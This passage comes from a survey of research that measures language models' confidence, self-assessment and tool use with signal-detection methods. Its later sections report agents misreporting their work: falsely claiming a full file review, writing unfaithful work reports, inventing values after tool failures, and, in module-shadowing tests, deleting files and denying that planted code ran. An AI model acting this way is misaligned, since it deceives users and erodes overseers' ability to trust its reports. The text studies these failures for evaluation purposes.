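Psychologists allow for this with a measure called meta-d', the d' an ideal observer would need to produce the recorded confidence ratings. Dividing meta-d' by the actual d' shows how much of the available evidence the ratings reflect. A model with a d' of 3 whose confidence has an AUROC of 0.80 has a meta-d' of about 2 and a ratio of about 0.67. A model with a d' of 1 and an AUROC of 0.66 has a ratio of 1, so its ratings reflect all the available evidence even though they are less useful for separating right answers from wrong ones.

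Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, used this measure on GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508. The models judged whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether a "the" was missing, then rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Each model did at least 10,000 trials per task. The ratios ranged from about 0.65 to 0.90, so all three models used a good part of the evidence, but not all of it.

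Across the nine combinations of model and task, AUROC correlated strongly with d' (rank correlation 0.9). In one comparison, AUROC ranked two models' self-judgment in the wrong order: Mistral judging speech against writing had a lower AUROC than DeepSeek judging sentiment, but a higher ratio. The ratio is therefore the better measure of how well a model judges itself, while AUROC better indicates how much its confidence will help a user. Servajean and Servajean mention recent evidence that the ratio depends partly on d' and bias, although psychologists had long assumed it was independent of both.

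Both measures need some wrong answers. Nazzal (2026), in *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning*, asked models to decide whether invented patients had Alzheimer-type decline or cognitive problems caused by depression. GPT-5.5 got all 108 scored trials right, so its AUROC was undefined. The much smaller GPT-4.1 nano had a high AUROC of 0.876 but a ratio of only 0.31. It made seven errors, too few for a firm estimate of the ratio.

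Nazzal's results also show that an average can hide overconfidence in some types of case. GPT-4.1 nano was underconfident overall, with average confidence of 78.4% and 93.5% of answers right. But in moderately clear Alzheimer-type cases with some conflicting signs of depression, its confidence averaged 72.8% and only 44.4% of its answers were right. Those figures come from nine trials on three patients, so they aren't precise, but these are the cases where a doctor would most want a warning.

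### Open-ended questions and token probabilities

Meta-d' requires a choice between two answers. An open question such as "Which city does David Soul come from?" offers no such choice, so there is no d' to divide meta-d' by. An earlier version of *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) used the ratio anyway, treating "right" and "wrong" as the two kinds of case. Both d' and meta-d' then come from the same table of confidence against correctness, so their ratio is close to 1 whatever the model does. Small departures from 1 mostly reflect the unequal widths of the evidence curves.

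The current version, from July 2026, asks instead how much the confidence reduces uncertainty about whether an answer is right:

share of information = *I*(correctness; confidence) / *H*(correctness)

*H* is the entropy of correctness, which measures how uncertain someone is about whether an answer is right before seeing the model's stated confidence. *I* is the mutual information, the amount by which seeing the confidence reduces that uncertainty. For both imaginary models above, *H* is 0.88 bits. The model that always says 70% scores 0 because its stated confidence removes none of the uncertainty, while the other scores 1 because its stated confidence removes all of it.

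Cacioli computed confidence in this study from token probabilities, the probabilities a model gives to each piece of text as it writes an answer, averaged on a logarithmic scale, rather than from what the models said about their confidence. A model can assign high probabilities to its words and still say that it is unsure, so results about one kind of confidence don't automatically apply to the other. Stated confidence also tends to cluster on a few values, whereas token probabilities vary continuously. Cacioli cites a study by Dai in which more than 78% of answers on a scale from 0 to 100 fell on three round numbers.

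Four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters each answered 8,000 factual questions at seven temperature settings, for 224,000 trials in all. On the main set of questions, the share of information ranged from 0.15 for Gemma 2 to 0.30 for the version of Llama 3 without assistant training. Every model's share was lowest on science and technology. To measure the benefit to a user, Cacioli kept only the more confident half of each model's answers. Llama's accuracy rose from 47.8% to 74.0%, and Gemma's from 62.7% to 80.1%. Llama gained more, but Gemma was still more accurate and so the better choice for a user who wanted right answers. The new measure ranked the four models in the same order as AUROC, which is simpler and would have been enough on this sample.

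The most striking claim in earlier versions of the paper was that the less accurate a model was, the more informative its confidence. That claim did not hold up after a marking error was corrected. The marking software had been rejecting right answers that came inside longer sentences, and it missed 53% of one model's right answers and 26% of another's. After the correction, Mistral's accuracy rose by 13.3 points, and it fell from first to third of the four models in how informative its confidence was. People who checked a sample found that 18.4% of the answers still marked wrong were right, so the small differences between models may change again.

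The same marking problem affects *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, in which Cacioli analysed three of these models. Cacioli argued that Mistral separated its right and wrong answers better than Llama 3 Instruct did, although Mistral's ECE was slightly worse. With the corrected marks, Llama separates them better. The example of the two imaginary models still proves that ECE can hide such differences.

Other findings in that paper help interpret token probabilities. Raising the temperature from 0.1 to 2.0 cut the accuracy of Llama 3 without assistant training from 59.2% to 33.6%, while the AUROC of its confidence rose from 0.75 to 0.86. Its wrong answers had become easier to identify, although the model had gained no knowledge. The version with assistant training separated right from wrong answers about as well as the version without it but had a different criterion, which suggests that the training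 mainly moved the threshold.

Token probabilities also reflect how natural the wording is, so a fluent wrong answer can get as high a probability as the right one. Cacioli found that a model usually gave the official right answer no higher a probability than its own wrong answer, but a clearly higher probability than randomly chosen wrong answers.

### Predicting success at a task

Before giving a model a long job, a user needs its estimate of whether it will succeed. In the Python experiment described earlier, Barkan and colleagues found that every model's estimates were too high, but that most models were better than chance at telling which tasks they could do. To study how the estimates affect decisions, they also offered each model nine programming tasks in a row. For each task it accepted, the model earned a dollar if it succeeded and lost a dollar if it failed. The researchers chose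 tasks of which the model could do half, so accepting every task, or accepting at random, would break even on average.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned from its failures to accept only about half of the offers, and its profits rose. Its AUROC did not improve. It could already distinguish, to some extent, the tasks it would complete from those it would fail, but this earned it little until it began declining offers. GPT-4.1 barely changed how many offers it accepted and made almost nothing. All the models' decisions roughly fitted their stated probabilities, so the poor decisions came from inflated estimates. This also suggests that the stated probabilities reflected the estimates the models acted on.

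Working on a task didn't reliably improve models' estimates of whether they would succeed. Barkan and colleagues gave ten models 499 real software problems and asked for a new estimate after every tool call. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. The Sonnet models' confidence rose faster on problems they would solve than on those they wouldn't, so their discrimination improved at first. It then fell below its starting level as their confidence on the problems they would fail caught up. Only four of the ten models were significantly better at telling success from failure after submitting an answer than after the first step.

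*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found even larger errors with newer models on 100 harder software tasks. A fresh copy of each model reviewed the finished code without being able to run it and estimated the chance that it was correct. Gemini 3 Pro's average estimate was 77%, but 22% of its solutions worked. The researchers then told the reviewers to look for bugs before estimating.

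| Model | Tasks solved | Estimate, ordinary review | Estimate, looking for bugs | ECE, ordinary → bugs | AUROC, ordinary → bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 73% | 61% | 0.42 → 0.30 | 0.58 → 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 62% | 0.66 → 0.53 | 0.51 → 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 47% | 0.37 → 0.24 | 0.55 → 0.64 |

Looking for bugs gave the best calibration of the methods tested, but calibration can improve simply because the estimates are lower. For GPT-5.2 Codex, the estimates fell by 12 points on failed tasks and 11 on successful ones, so looking for bugs added no information about which tasks had failed. A standard statistical rescaling of the ordinary estimates brought the ECE down to 0.01 without any further review. With an AUROC of 0.58, the rescaled estimates must have been close to 35% for nearly every task, much like those of the model whose estimate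 is always 70%. For the other two models, the estimates fell further on failed tasks than on successful ones. That would help separate right answers from wrong ones, but with 100 tasks the difference could be due to chance.

The researchers also asked for estimates during the tasks. Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, and it fell about as much on tasks that succeeded as on those that failed. Barkan and colleagues saw the reverse in the Sonnet models. The prompt may be one reason, because it told the reviewer to consider signs of confusion.

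It isn't clear whether a model estimates its chance of success better before or after attempting a task. In Kaddour and colleagues' study, estimates made from the task description and the existing code had a slightly higher AUROC than ordinary reviews for all three models, but no difference was significant. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) found the opposite in mathematics, where Claude Sonnet 4.6's AUROC rose from 0.50 before answering to 0.79 afterwards, though the gains for factual recall were modest. Perhaps a failed attempt at a maths problem shows the model what is difficult, while finished code looks plausible whether or not it works.

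Smaller models seem to have more trouble both predicting and recognising success. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) tested three open models on tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands into a computer. On the easier of two benchmarks, predicted success exceeded actual success by 13 points for GLM-5.2, a large model, and by 22 and 38 points for two models with 9 billion parameters, Tmax-9B and Qwen3.5-9B. On the harder one, the gaps grew to 15, 24 and 41 points, because the models' predictions fell by less than their success rates. Qwen3.5-9B predicted an 88% chance of success on one task and then failed all 32 attempts.

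GLM-5.2's Brier score on the easier benchmark was 0.21. It solved 72.8% of tasks there on a single try, and stating 72.8% confidence for every task would have scored 0.20 or better. So even its estimates did little to separate the tasks it solved from the ones it failed.

Suvarna and colleagues tested whether models could recognize successful attempts by showing each model the same 32 attempts at each task, all by Qwen3.5-9B, and asking it to choose the one most likely to have worked. Choosing at random would have been right 42% of the time. Perfect choices would have reached only 85%, because some tasks had no successful attempt. GLM-5.2 reached 64.6%, Tmax-9B 55.4% and Qwen3.5-9B 54.2%. On one task from the harder benchmark, Qwen3.5-9B rated 31 of its 32 attempts as successes, though only one had succeeded.

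### Deciding whether to solve or delegate

A model can also express its confidence by choosing what to do. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) had small open models decide, before attempting a problem, whether to solve it themselves or hand it to a stronger model. The researchers then had the model try the problem five times. They counted the model as able to solve a maths problem if at least one of the five answers was right, and a multiple-choice science question if at least three were.

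A model can choose to solve about the right share of problems while still misjudging which ones it can solve. One version of Qwen3-4B, trained on examples of decisions to solve or delegate with explanations by a stronger model, chose to solve 82.4% of the maths problems and could solve 81.8%. Yet only 79.0% of its decisions were correct, compared with the 81.8% it would have got right by never delegating.

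Without special training, the models mostly chose to solve everything. Yang and colleagues compared several ways of improving these decisions. In supervised training, the model imitates correct decisions. In reinforcement learning, it writes out its reasons and a decision, and is rewarded if the decision matches whether it could solve the problem at the start. After reinforcement learning, Qwen3-4B made the correct decision on 87.8% of the maths problems.

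Training of this kind can damage the ability the model is supposed to judge. Models that learned to give only the label "solve" or "delegate" kept on average 33.7% of their performance in maths and 19.9% in science. A model could thus learn labels that match its abilities before training but not after. Yang and colleagues therefore measured each model's abilities again after training, and found that reinforcement learning left those abilities essentially unchanged.

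### Whether the gain transfers

The improvement carried over to some new subjects. Yang and colleagues scored decisions with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to the problems a model can and can't solve and is 1 when every decision is correct. On Python programming, which none of the training covered, Qwen3-1.7B scored 0.36 before training and 0.64 after training on maths problems. Qwen3-4B went from 0.41 to 0.63 after training on science questions. Transfer from maths to science was weaker, and on that test Qwen3-4B scored slightly lower with reinforcement learning than with two of the three supervised methods.

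A model could do this by learning which problems are hard for language models in general. To check, the researchers measured how often another model, OLMoE, solved each programming problem. After they controlled for OLMoE's success rate, the decisions still correlated at 0.22 to 0.32 with the deciding model's own success rate. After they controlled for the model's own success rate, the correlation with OLMoE's was only 0.04 to 0.09. So the decisions reflect something specific to the model, or at least to models like it. OLMoE comes from a different family, and a near-twin like the ones Song, Mahowald and Hu used would be a harder test.

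For a user, where the signal comes from matters less than how useful it is. When a much larger model answered the maths problems that Qwen3-4B declined, the pair got 80% right overall. Sending the larger model the same number of problems chosen at random gave 72%, and using it for every problem gave 86%.

Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, tested a simpler self-description. They asked a model a trivia question and, in a separate conversation, asked whether it knew the answer. A yes counts as a hit if the model's answer was right and as a false alarm if it was wrong. They used the rates of hits and false alarms to calculate a d' for self-knowledge.

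Results from two of the leading models tested show why simple agreement is a poor score here. Gemini 3 Flash's yes or no matched its actual performance on 90.7% of questions, but it got 92.7% of the questions right, so always saying yes would have matched more often. Its published rates imply that it said yes to about 97% of the questions it got right and 88% of those it got wrong, for a d' of 0.68. Claude Sonnet 4.5's yes or no matched on only 81.9% of questions, but it said yes to about 84% of those it got right and 53% of those it got wrong, for a higher d' of 0.95.

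Park and colleagues then trained five small open models. Their method makes many copies of a model with small random changes, scores each copy on both its answers and its claims to know them, and shifts the model towards the better copies. Qwen2.5 1.5B's d' rose from 0.20 to 0.93, and the other four ended between 0.89 and 1.02. For the three Qwen models, they also computed a graded score from the probabilities of "yes" and "no". Its AUROC rose to about 0.75, so the gain wasn't just a change in how readily the models said yes.

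The researchers report that the gains held on other sets of questions, in other languages, and in a format that let the model reply "I don't know" instead of answering. In that format, Qwen2.5 3B's choice to answer or abstain matched its knowledge on 78.1% of questions, up from 59.9%. This is again a measure of simple agreement, which can also rise because a model abstains more.

Park and colleagues' last test used invented facts, so that a model couldn't rely on how familiar a topic was from its original training. Qwen2.5 1.5B learned half of a set of fictional questions and answers, then had the self-knowledge training on real trivia. Its d' on the fictional questions was 0.65, compared with 0.20 without that training, which Park and colleagues take as evidence that the model consults its own knowledge. The other published figures make this doubtful. The model got 51.09% of the fictional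 questions right, so if it had always said it didn't know the answer, it would have been correct about itself 48.91% of the time. Its actual figure was 48.97%, so it must have said no to nearly every question. The d' therefore depends on a few yes answers, much as LLaVA's test on lamps had almost nothing to measure because the model always answered yes.

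## Checking tool use against the record of what was done

A model that uses tools has to estimate whether it will succeed, decide when to use a tool, notice when one fails, and report truthfully what it did. Evaluators can answer many questions about the report from the harness's log. But the log doesn't show whether a call was worth making or whether the model realised that a result was useless, so those questions need discrimination tests.

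### Deciding when to use a tool

The When2Call benchmark gives a model a user's request and a list of tools. The model must choose one of four replies: call a tool, ask for missing information, say that it can't answer, or answer directly. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues compare two small models on it, Gemma 2 9B and Phi-3.5-mini. Their balanced accuracy (the average of the score on requests that need a tool call and the score on requests that don't) is nearly the same, at 0.65 and 0.64. But Gemma rarely calls a tool, even when it should, while Phi calls one on most requests, including many that don't need it.

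The criterion, c, is +0.76 for Gemma and −0.64 for Phi. Together with the accuracies, these values imply that Gemma calls a tool on roughly 40% of the requests that need one and 10% of those that don't, while Phi calls one on roughly 86% and 58%. That gives a d' of about 1.0 for Gemma and 0.9 for Phi, so they tell the two kinds of request apart about equally well. Gemma would do better on this benchmark if it called tools more often, and Phi would do better if it called them less often.

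The value of c depends on which requests a benchmark happens to contain, so testers can't compare it across benchmarks. Dong and colleagues built a test called FlipAct to get round this. Each question describes a situation, gives the goal of returning it to normal, and asks whether using a certain tool is a wise choice. The state of the situation has a number *v*, which is 0 when everything is normal, and the tool changes it by *m*. The evidence score is

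ΔU = |*v*| − |*v* + *m*|

which measures how much closer to normal the tool brings things. The right answer is yes if the score is above zero. For example, a humidifier adds two steps of moisture to a room, and an industrial dehumidifier removes three.

| | Humidifier (+2) | Industrial dehumidifier (−3) |
|---|---|---|
| Very dry room (−2) | 2 − 0 = +2, yes | 2 − 5 = −3, no |
| Dangerously wet room (+3) | 3 − 5 = −2, no | 3 − 0 = +3, yes |

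Dong and colleagues call these four questions a quad. Each column is a matched pair. If a model's answers depend on what a humidifier is for but not on the room, it will give the same answer to both questions in a column.

Dong and colleagues put 1,880 questions to each model, 840 of them in complete quads, and fitted an S-shaped curve to the answers:

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(ΔU − τ)))

The slope *a* measures sensitivity, since a steeper curve means the answers depend more on the evidence. The crossing point τ, the score at which the curve reaches 50%, serves as the criterion. If τ is above zero, the model is more cautious about acting than the rule prescribes.

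Qwen3-32B and Qwen3.5-27B have almost the same slope, 0.58 and 0.57, but their crossing points are 0.14 and 2.68. For the humidifier in the very dry room, the fitted curves give a 75% chance of a yes from Qwen3-32B and 40% from Qwen3.5-27B. For the humidifier in the wet room, the chances are 22% and 6%. Qwen3.5-27B makes fewer harmful choices but also fewer helpful ones.

The 44 models were open and had at most 70 billion parameters. Sensitivity mostly rose with size within a family, for example from 0.34 for Qwen3-4B to 0.58 for Qwen3-32B. Dong and colleagues also compared FlipAct with four other benchmarks of when to act, using the 18 models with the most reliable estimates. Models with steeper slopes tended to have a higher d' on three of the four, including When2Call, with correlations of about 0.7. There was no relation on the fourth.

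With reasoning turned off, 18 of the 21 models whose crossing point Dong and colleagues could determine well were cautious, meaning that they said yes less often than the rule warranted. Size doesn't determine the criterion, since two releases of Mistral Small with 24 billion parameters each had crossing points of +2.18 and −1.10. A model's caution on FlipAct also didn't predict its caution on When2Call (the correlation with c there was −0.01), so finding out whether a model is too eager with a particular set of tools requires testing it with those tools.

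The models responded to the sign of the evidence but not its size. The table gives the median share of yes answers among those 21 models.

| Evidence score | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 | +3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes answers | 14% | 17% | 13% | 40% | 43% | 52% | 46% |

The share of yes answers jumps between scores of −1 and 0 and changes little on either side. At a score of 0, the tool works in the right direction but goes too far, as an ice bath would for someone slightly hot, and leaves things no better than before. Models accepted such actions about as often as helpful ones. They accepted fewer in plainer cases, such as when a tool lacked its power supply or fuel. The median share of yes answers was then 29%, compared with 66% when the supply was there.

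The finding about size is less certain than the finding about direction. A question conveys size only through words like "slightly" and the choice of tool, and judges can reasonably differ about how strong a tool is. When GLM-4-32B rated 150 of the tools again, it agreed with the recorded strength for only 67% of them. No people took the test, so we don't know whether they would pay more attention to size. The jump also means a smooth curve fits the answers only loosely. For nine of the 21 models, the share of yes answers didn't reach 50% at any score, so the crossing point is more useful for ranking models than as an exact value.

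A model can also appear cautious because it tends to answer "no" however the question is worded. To check for this, Dong and colleagues reversed the question, for example by asking whether using the tool would be a mistake. Four of the 16 models they tested this way, including Qwen3.5-27B, mostly answered "no" to both versions. When this tendency was accounted for, those four models' crossing points were close to zero. The other 12 models remained cautious.

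Even rewording a request without reversing it can change what a model does. *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B switched between calling and not calling a tool on 85% of questions about graphs when the wording varied. Mistral Small 24B switched on 38% of them, but its overall rate of tool calls varied by only six percentage points because switches in opposite directions cancelled out.

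If a model's criterion is wrong for a job, developers can shift it without changing how well the model tells the cases apart. Dong and colleagues shifted the criterion by adding a fixed pattern to the models' activations. They tested five models on five benchmarks. Pushing the models towards acting clearly lowered balanced accuracy in 12 of the 25 combinations and clearly raised it in two. When they used 50 labelled examples from each benchmark to choose the direction and strength of the push, balanced accuracy clearly fell in one combination and clearly rose in five.

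### Noticing that a tool failed

Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, studied what a model does after it calls the right tool and gets an unusable result. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for facts that only a tool could supply, such as the balance of a fictional bank account. The harness made the model call the tool and always returned an unusable result, even when the model retried. Some failures came with an error status. In the others, the tool returned the status "ok" with a value that was missing, hidden, out of date or unreadable.

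Suppose the tool gives the balance as "#Zx!!". An honest answer would be that the account service returned an unreadable value. Answering $4,182.30 would be a fabrication, and so would reporting the balance as "#Zx!!" without a warning. Sethi and colleagues also count it as dishonest if the model answers that it has no access to account balances, because the tool provides that access. A larger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, sorted the answers.

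The main analysis covers 688 questions, 86 for each kind of failure. The prompt told the model to base its answer on the value the tool returned. Overall, 14.1% of answers were dishonest.

| What the tool returned | Status | Dishonest answers |
|---|---|---|
| "[REDACTED]" in place of the value | ok | 45.3% |
| A garbled value | ok | 23.3% |
| Out-of-date information | ok | 18.6% |
| A record without the necessary field | ok | 14.0% |
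| An empty result | ok | 8.1% |
| A result cut off before the value | ok | 3.5% |
| A server error | error | 0% |
| A timeout | error | 0% |

With 172 signalled failures, the true rate for these could still be about 2%, but the contrast with unsignalled failures is clear. The rates for hidden and garbled values may overstate how often a user would be deceived, because they combine invented values with answers such as a balance of "[REDACTED]", which a user would know was wrong.

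The same contrast appears in other models. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) planted faults in the tools of six models as they worked through 24 multi-step tasks. The models treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials when the tool returned an explicit error, and in 58.8% when it returned a plausible but wrong value. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials with no planted fault. If that is the false-alarm rate, d' is about 2.0 for explicit errors and 0.8 for wrong values. These figures are rough because the tools also produced some real errors that weren't planted. The low score on wrong values doesn't entirely reflect a weakness in the models, since a number that is off by 30% may give no hint that it is wrong.

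In Kraishan's experiment, noticing a fault and responding to it turned out to be separate abilities. Reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often than non-reasoning models from the same families, but changed their next step 10.4 points more often. The two groups recovered about equally well.

*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) likewise found that the type of fault mattered more than the model. Between 6% and 26% of runs with a fault ended in a confident fabrication. The rate reached 38% for faults that returned partial data, while outright refusals by the tool mostly led to honest reports of failure. The cut-off results in the table above had a low rate, but they had lost the value the user wanted, whereas partial data can still produce an answer that looks complete.

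When a model misses a fault that produces no error message, the mistake usually reaches the user. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) changed one detail in a model's first tool call, for example by requesting the weather in Manchester instead of London. The model could discover the change only from the result. When the altered call ran without an error, the models failed 186 of 277 tasks (67%) that they otherwise got right.

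#### Making the model choose between OK and FAILED

Sethi and colleagues reduced the rate of dishonest answers from 14.1% to 0.87%, or from 97 answers to 6, by adding a short instruction to the prompt. It told the model to write a line before answering that gave the retrieval status as either OK or FAILED. An instruction to verify the result, which didn't name failure as an option, reduced the rate only to 6.5%. In Kraishan's experiment, asking models to check each result did not change how often they noticed a fault.

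The status line makes the model answer a forced choice between two options, one of which is failure, before it gives a free report of any value. Without the line, a model asked for a balance will tend to write one, and nothing in the request suggests any other kind of answer. Sethi and colleagues think naming failure as an option makes the difference. The instruction also lists what counts as failure, including errors, empty results, hidden values and unreadable text. That list covers most of the failures in the benchmark, so it may explain part of the difference.

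Every result in the benchmark was unusable, so a model that wrote FAILED every time would have had a perfect score. The score therefore doesn't show that the model could already tell good results from bad ones and only needed the right question. The instruction may have made the model more likely to report failure without making it any better at recognising one. A tester can check this by adding a matched question for each failure, in which the same tool returns a usable value, and counting how often the model still writes FAILED.

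The main results also come from a single model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is now old. Sethi and colleagues tried three other models with some of the prompts, but not with the status line. They also added the line to the standard prompts of three popular harnesses, using the same Gemini model. With the prompt from one of these, CrewAI, the dishonest rate on half of the subject areas fell from 28.3% to 6.1%. None of the nine harness prompts they examined included instructions for when a tool fails.

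Software can read the line and stop a bad answer before it reaches the user. When the model wrote FAILED, the judge found the answer honest more than 99.6% of the time. When the model left the line out, it fabricated a value in nearly half of cases, so software should treat a missing line as a warning.

A developer can also change the tool so that it signals its failures. *SilentProbe* (2026) shows that commercial services often fail silently. One service accepts job types such as "fellowship" and "temporary", but for "internship" or "freelance" it returns no results and a success status. A model using it could easily tell a student that there are no internships. The study also altered requests to five services. When a service described its permitted terms only in prose, 21 of 36 altered requests failed silently, but none did when software could check the terms.

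### Comparing a report with the log

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) compared twelve models' final reports with the logs of their work on OverclaimBench, a set of five tasks. In each task, the model had to review a collection of files, write a one-page brief and explain how it scoped the review. The tasks included a security audit of 100 files and a review of 240 mathematical proofs. Each collection was small enough for the models to read in full.

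Each model did each task 20 times, except for three tasks that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused, for a total of 1,140 runs. In 67.9% of the runs, the model left at least one file unopened. Of these incomplete runs, 52.8% ended with a false claim of a full review, and another 27.5% ended with a report that didn't disclose the unopened files. Smyth and colleagues call both kinds misleading, for a total of 80.4% (the difference is due to rounding). The table gives the results for some of the models as shares of all runs.

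| Model | Opened every file | Admitted a gap | Didn't disclose the gap | Falsely claimed a full review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 13% | 1% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 25% | 0% | 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41% | 3% | 22% | 34% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 22% | 3% | 31% | 44% |
| Grok 4.6 | 18% | 20% | 54% | 8% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43% | 10% | 5% | 42% |
| All twelve models | 32% | 13% | 19% | 36% |

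Leaving out the gap is a milder fault than lying about it, but the combined figure doesn't separate the two. Grok 4.6 was misleading in about three quarters of its incomplete runs, much like Claude Fable 5, but Grok mostly left the gap out, while Fable almost always made a false claim.

Smyth and colleagues counted a file as opened if a tool, even a search, showed the model at least one line that appears in no other file. Of the runs that opened every file by this standard, 17.8% had read less than half of the lines. The researchers never counted such a run as misleading, even if the model said that it had read everything in full, so they would probably have found more false claims with a stricter definition.

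Software worked out which files a model had opened, so the 67.9% doesn't depend on anyone's judgment. The 80.4% depends on the judgment of another model, Claude Opus 4.8, which read the final message, any saved report and the list of opened and unopened files, but not the log itself. It decided whether the text claimed a full review, admitted a gap or left it out. This split is sensible because finding a file's text in a log is mechanical, while deciding whether "I reviewed the repository" claims that every file was read requires judgment.

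The false claims often concealed real problems. Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files, such as a fraud alarm whose response was switched off. Models missed 58.2% of the defects in runs with a false claim of full review, compared with 32.4% in runs that opened every file. Models that admitted a gap missed even more, 76.8%. In both cases the models missed more largely because they had read less, and the false claim itself didn't cause the misses. Models reported a defect 83.2% of the time when the evidence for it had reached them, and only 1.8% of the time otherwise. Admitting the gap is still more useful to users, because it lets them ask for the rest of the review, which a false claim gives them no reason to do.

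More thorough work doesn't guarantee more honest reports. In a further 1,200 runs, Smyth and colleagues either required six of the models to share the work with subagents (other copies of a model that each do part of a task) or forbade it. With subagents, incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195 out of 600, but the share of incomplete reviews that were misleading rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. Misleading reports still fell from 46% to 31% of all runs.

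Smyth and colleagues designed the tasks to require thorough reading, because simpler collections didn't reliably produce the fault, and they tried out their designs mainly on Claude Opus. The 67.9% therefore can't be used to estimate how often models skip files in everyday work. A sample of ordinary sessions is better evidence for that. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined 435 reports from real programming sessions and found that 37.2% contained at least one claim that was false or went beyond what the records supported.

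They also studied 339 claims that models had withdrawn after a user objected. In 69.3% of these, the model had overstated its success, which a log of actions may not reveal. In one session, a model added code to create a database's missing tables and said that the tables would now exist. The model had made the edit, but the code skipped every command because each one began with a comment, and the user got the same errors as before. Someone has to run the program to check a claim like this. Users needed 4.3 further messages on average to sort out such problems.

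A claim to have checked something is even harder to verify. Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single proof with a faulty step and asked for the usual sign-off. In the runs where the model approved the proof, it restated the faulty step in its correct form and said it had checked the argument line by line. The log would support a claim that the model read the file, but only the planted fault shows that the check failed. Testers therefore need items with known errors to verify that a model has checked something.

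The model must also be unable to alter the log. *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026) describes tests in which a planted file imitated a software module that the model's program needed, so that running the program also ran the planted code. The planted code ran in 62 trials. In 46 of them, the model showed some awareness of the risk during its work, but only 13 final reports mentioned the security issue, and some of those falsely denied that the code had run. In some trials, the model also deleted or overwrote the file that the planted code left behind. The researchers could still tell what had happened because a separate log of the file system recorded each change.

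Most users don't keep such logs, and they can't count on spotting the worst cases themselves. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) asked 73 experienced users about ways a model can mishandle a task, including misreporting what it did. The failures the users rated most severe were also the ones they thought hardest to notice.

Yang and colleagues show that another model can do much of the checking if it has the log. They gave GPT-6 Astra the reports and the logs of the work that preceded them. It scored about 80% when they just asked it to find unfaithful claims, and 93% when they had it check the claims one at a time using a list of common kinds of misreporting.

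### When the harness causes the fault

A log may show no tool call because the harness never carried out the model's request. Gurram found this while measuring how often 13 mostly older models reported results from tools that never ran. The rate ranged from 0% for GPT-4o to 42.5% for Hermes 3 8B, a small open model.

Each model was supposed to write either a tool request or a final answer, but models sometimes wrote both at once. The harness checked for a final answer first and ended the episode as soon as it found one, so the tool never ran. For the proprietary models, Gurram counted 469 episodes without a tool call, and 462 of them had ended this way. A tester who saw only the empty log and the confident answer would conclude that the model had pretended to use a tool, when it had asked for one.

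The fabrication is still partly due to the model, which wrote a result before it had one. GPT-4o never did this in 50 episodes in the same harness. But a harness that stopped the model after its request and supplied the real result would have prevented it. Qwen2.5-14B called tools in 61% of episodes in Gurram's harness and in 93.5% when it used its built-in format for tool calls. The fabrication rates therefore apply to each model in this harness and may be quite different in others.

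The fault also distorted other measurements. Gemini 2.0 Flash ran no tool in 94% of its ordinary episodes, yet it scored 63.4% on a simple check that looked for words from the task description in the answer. An invented forecast for Mumbai, for example, would still contain the word "Mumbai". When Gurram checked the calls and compared the answers with what the tools should have returned, the score was 5.6%. In an earlier analysis, the model was recorded as rejecting 95% of the errors planted in its tool calls, but it had made almost no calls where errors could be planted.

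A tester who finds a false report of tool use should read the model's raw output as well as the log of completed calls. If the output contains a request that the harness dropped, the tester should fix the harness and rerun the test before blaming the model.

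## When a model holds information that its answers do not show

A model can fail a discrimination test even though its activations carry the information it needed. LLaVA answered yes to every question about lamps, but a forced choice showed that it was using the pictures. Sometimes even a better question doesn't reveal the information, and a researcher has to examine the activations.

A model produces an answer in two steps. In encoding, it turns its input into activations, which may or may not carry the difference between the two kinds of case. In readout, the rest of the network turns those activations into an answer. A fault in either step can produce the same wrong answer. If the model never encoded the difference, rewording the question afterwards won't recover it. If the fault is in the readout, a different question, a new threshold or a little training may be enough to correct the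 answer.

Researchers usually examine encoding with a linear probe. They run the model on several hundred items with known answers and record the activations *h* at one layer and one position in the text. They then fit weights *w* and a constant *b* so that the score

*w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *b*

is high for one kind of case and low for the other. If the same weights also separate new items, the activations carry the difference in a form that a weighted sum can extract. The new items should differ from the old ones in topic, author or structure, or the probe may succeed by recognising near-copies.

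### A threshold in the wrong place

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, gave Qwen3-0.6B, a very small language model, 1,200 questions about whether a conclusion followed from some premises. Half the conclusions were valid, and the other half each contained one edit that made them invalid. The model answered yes every time. A linear probe, tested on logical structures it hadn't been trained on, separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96.

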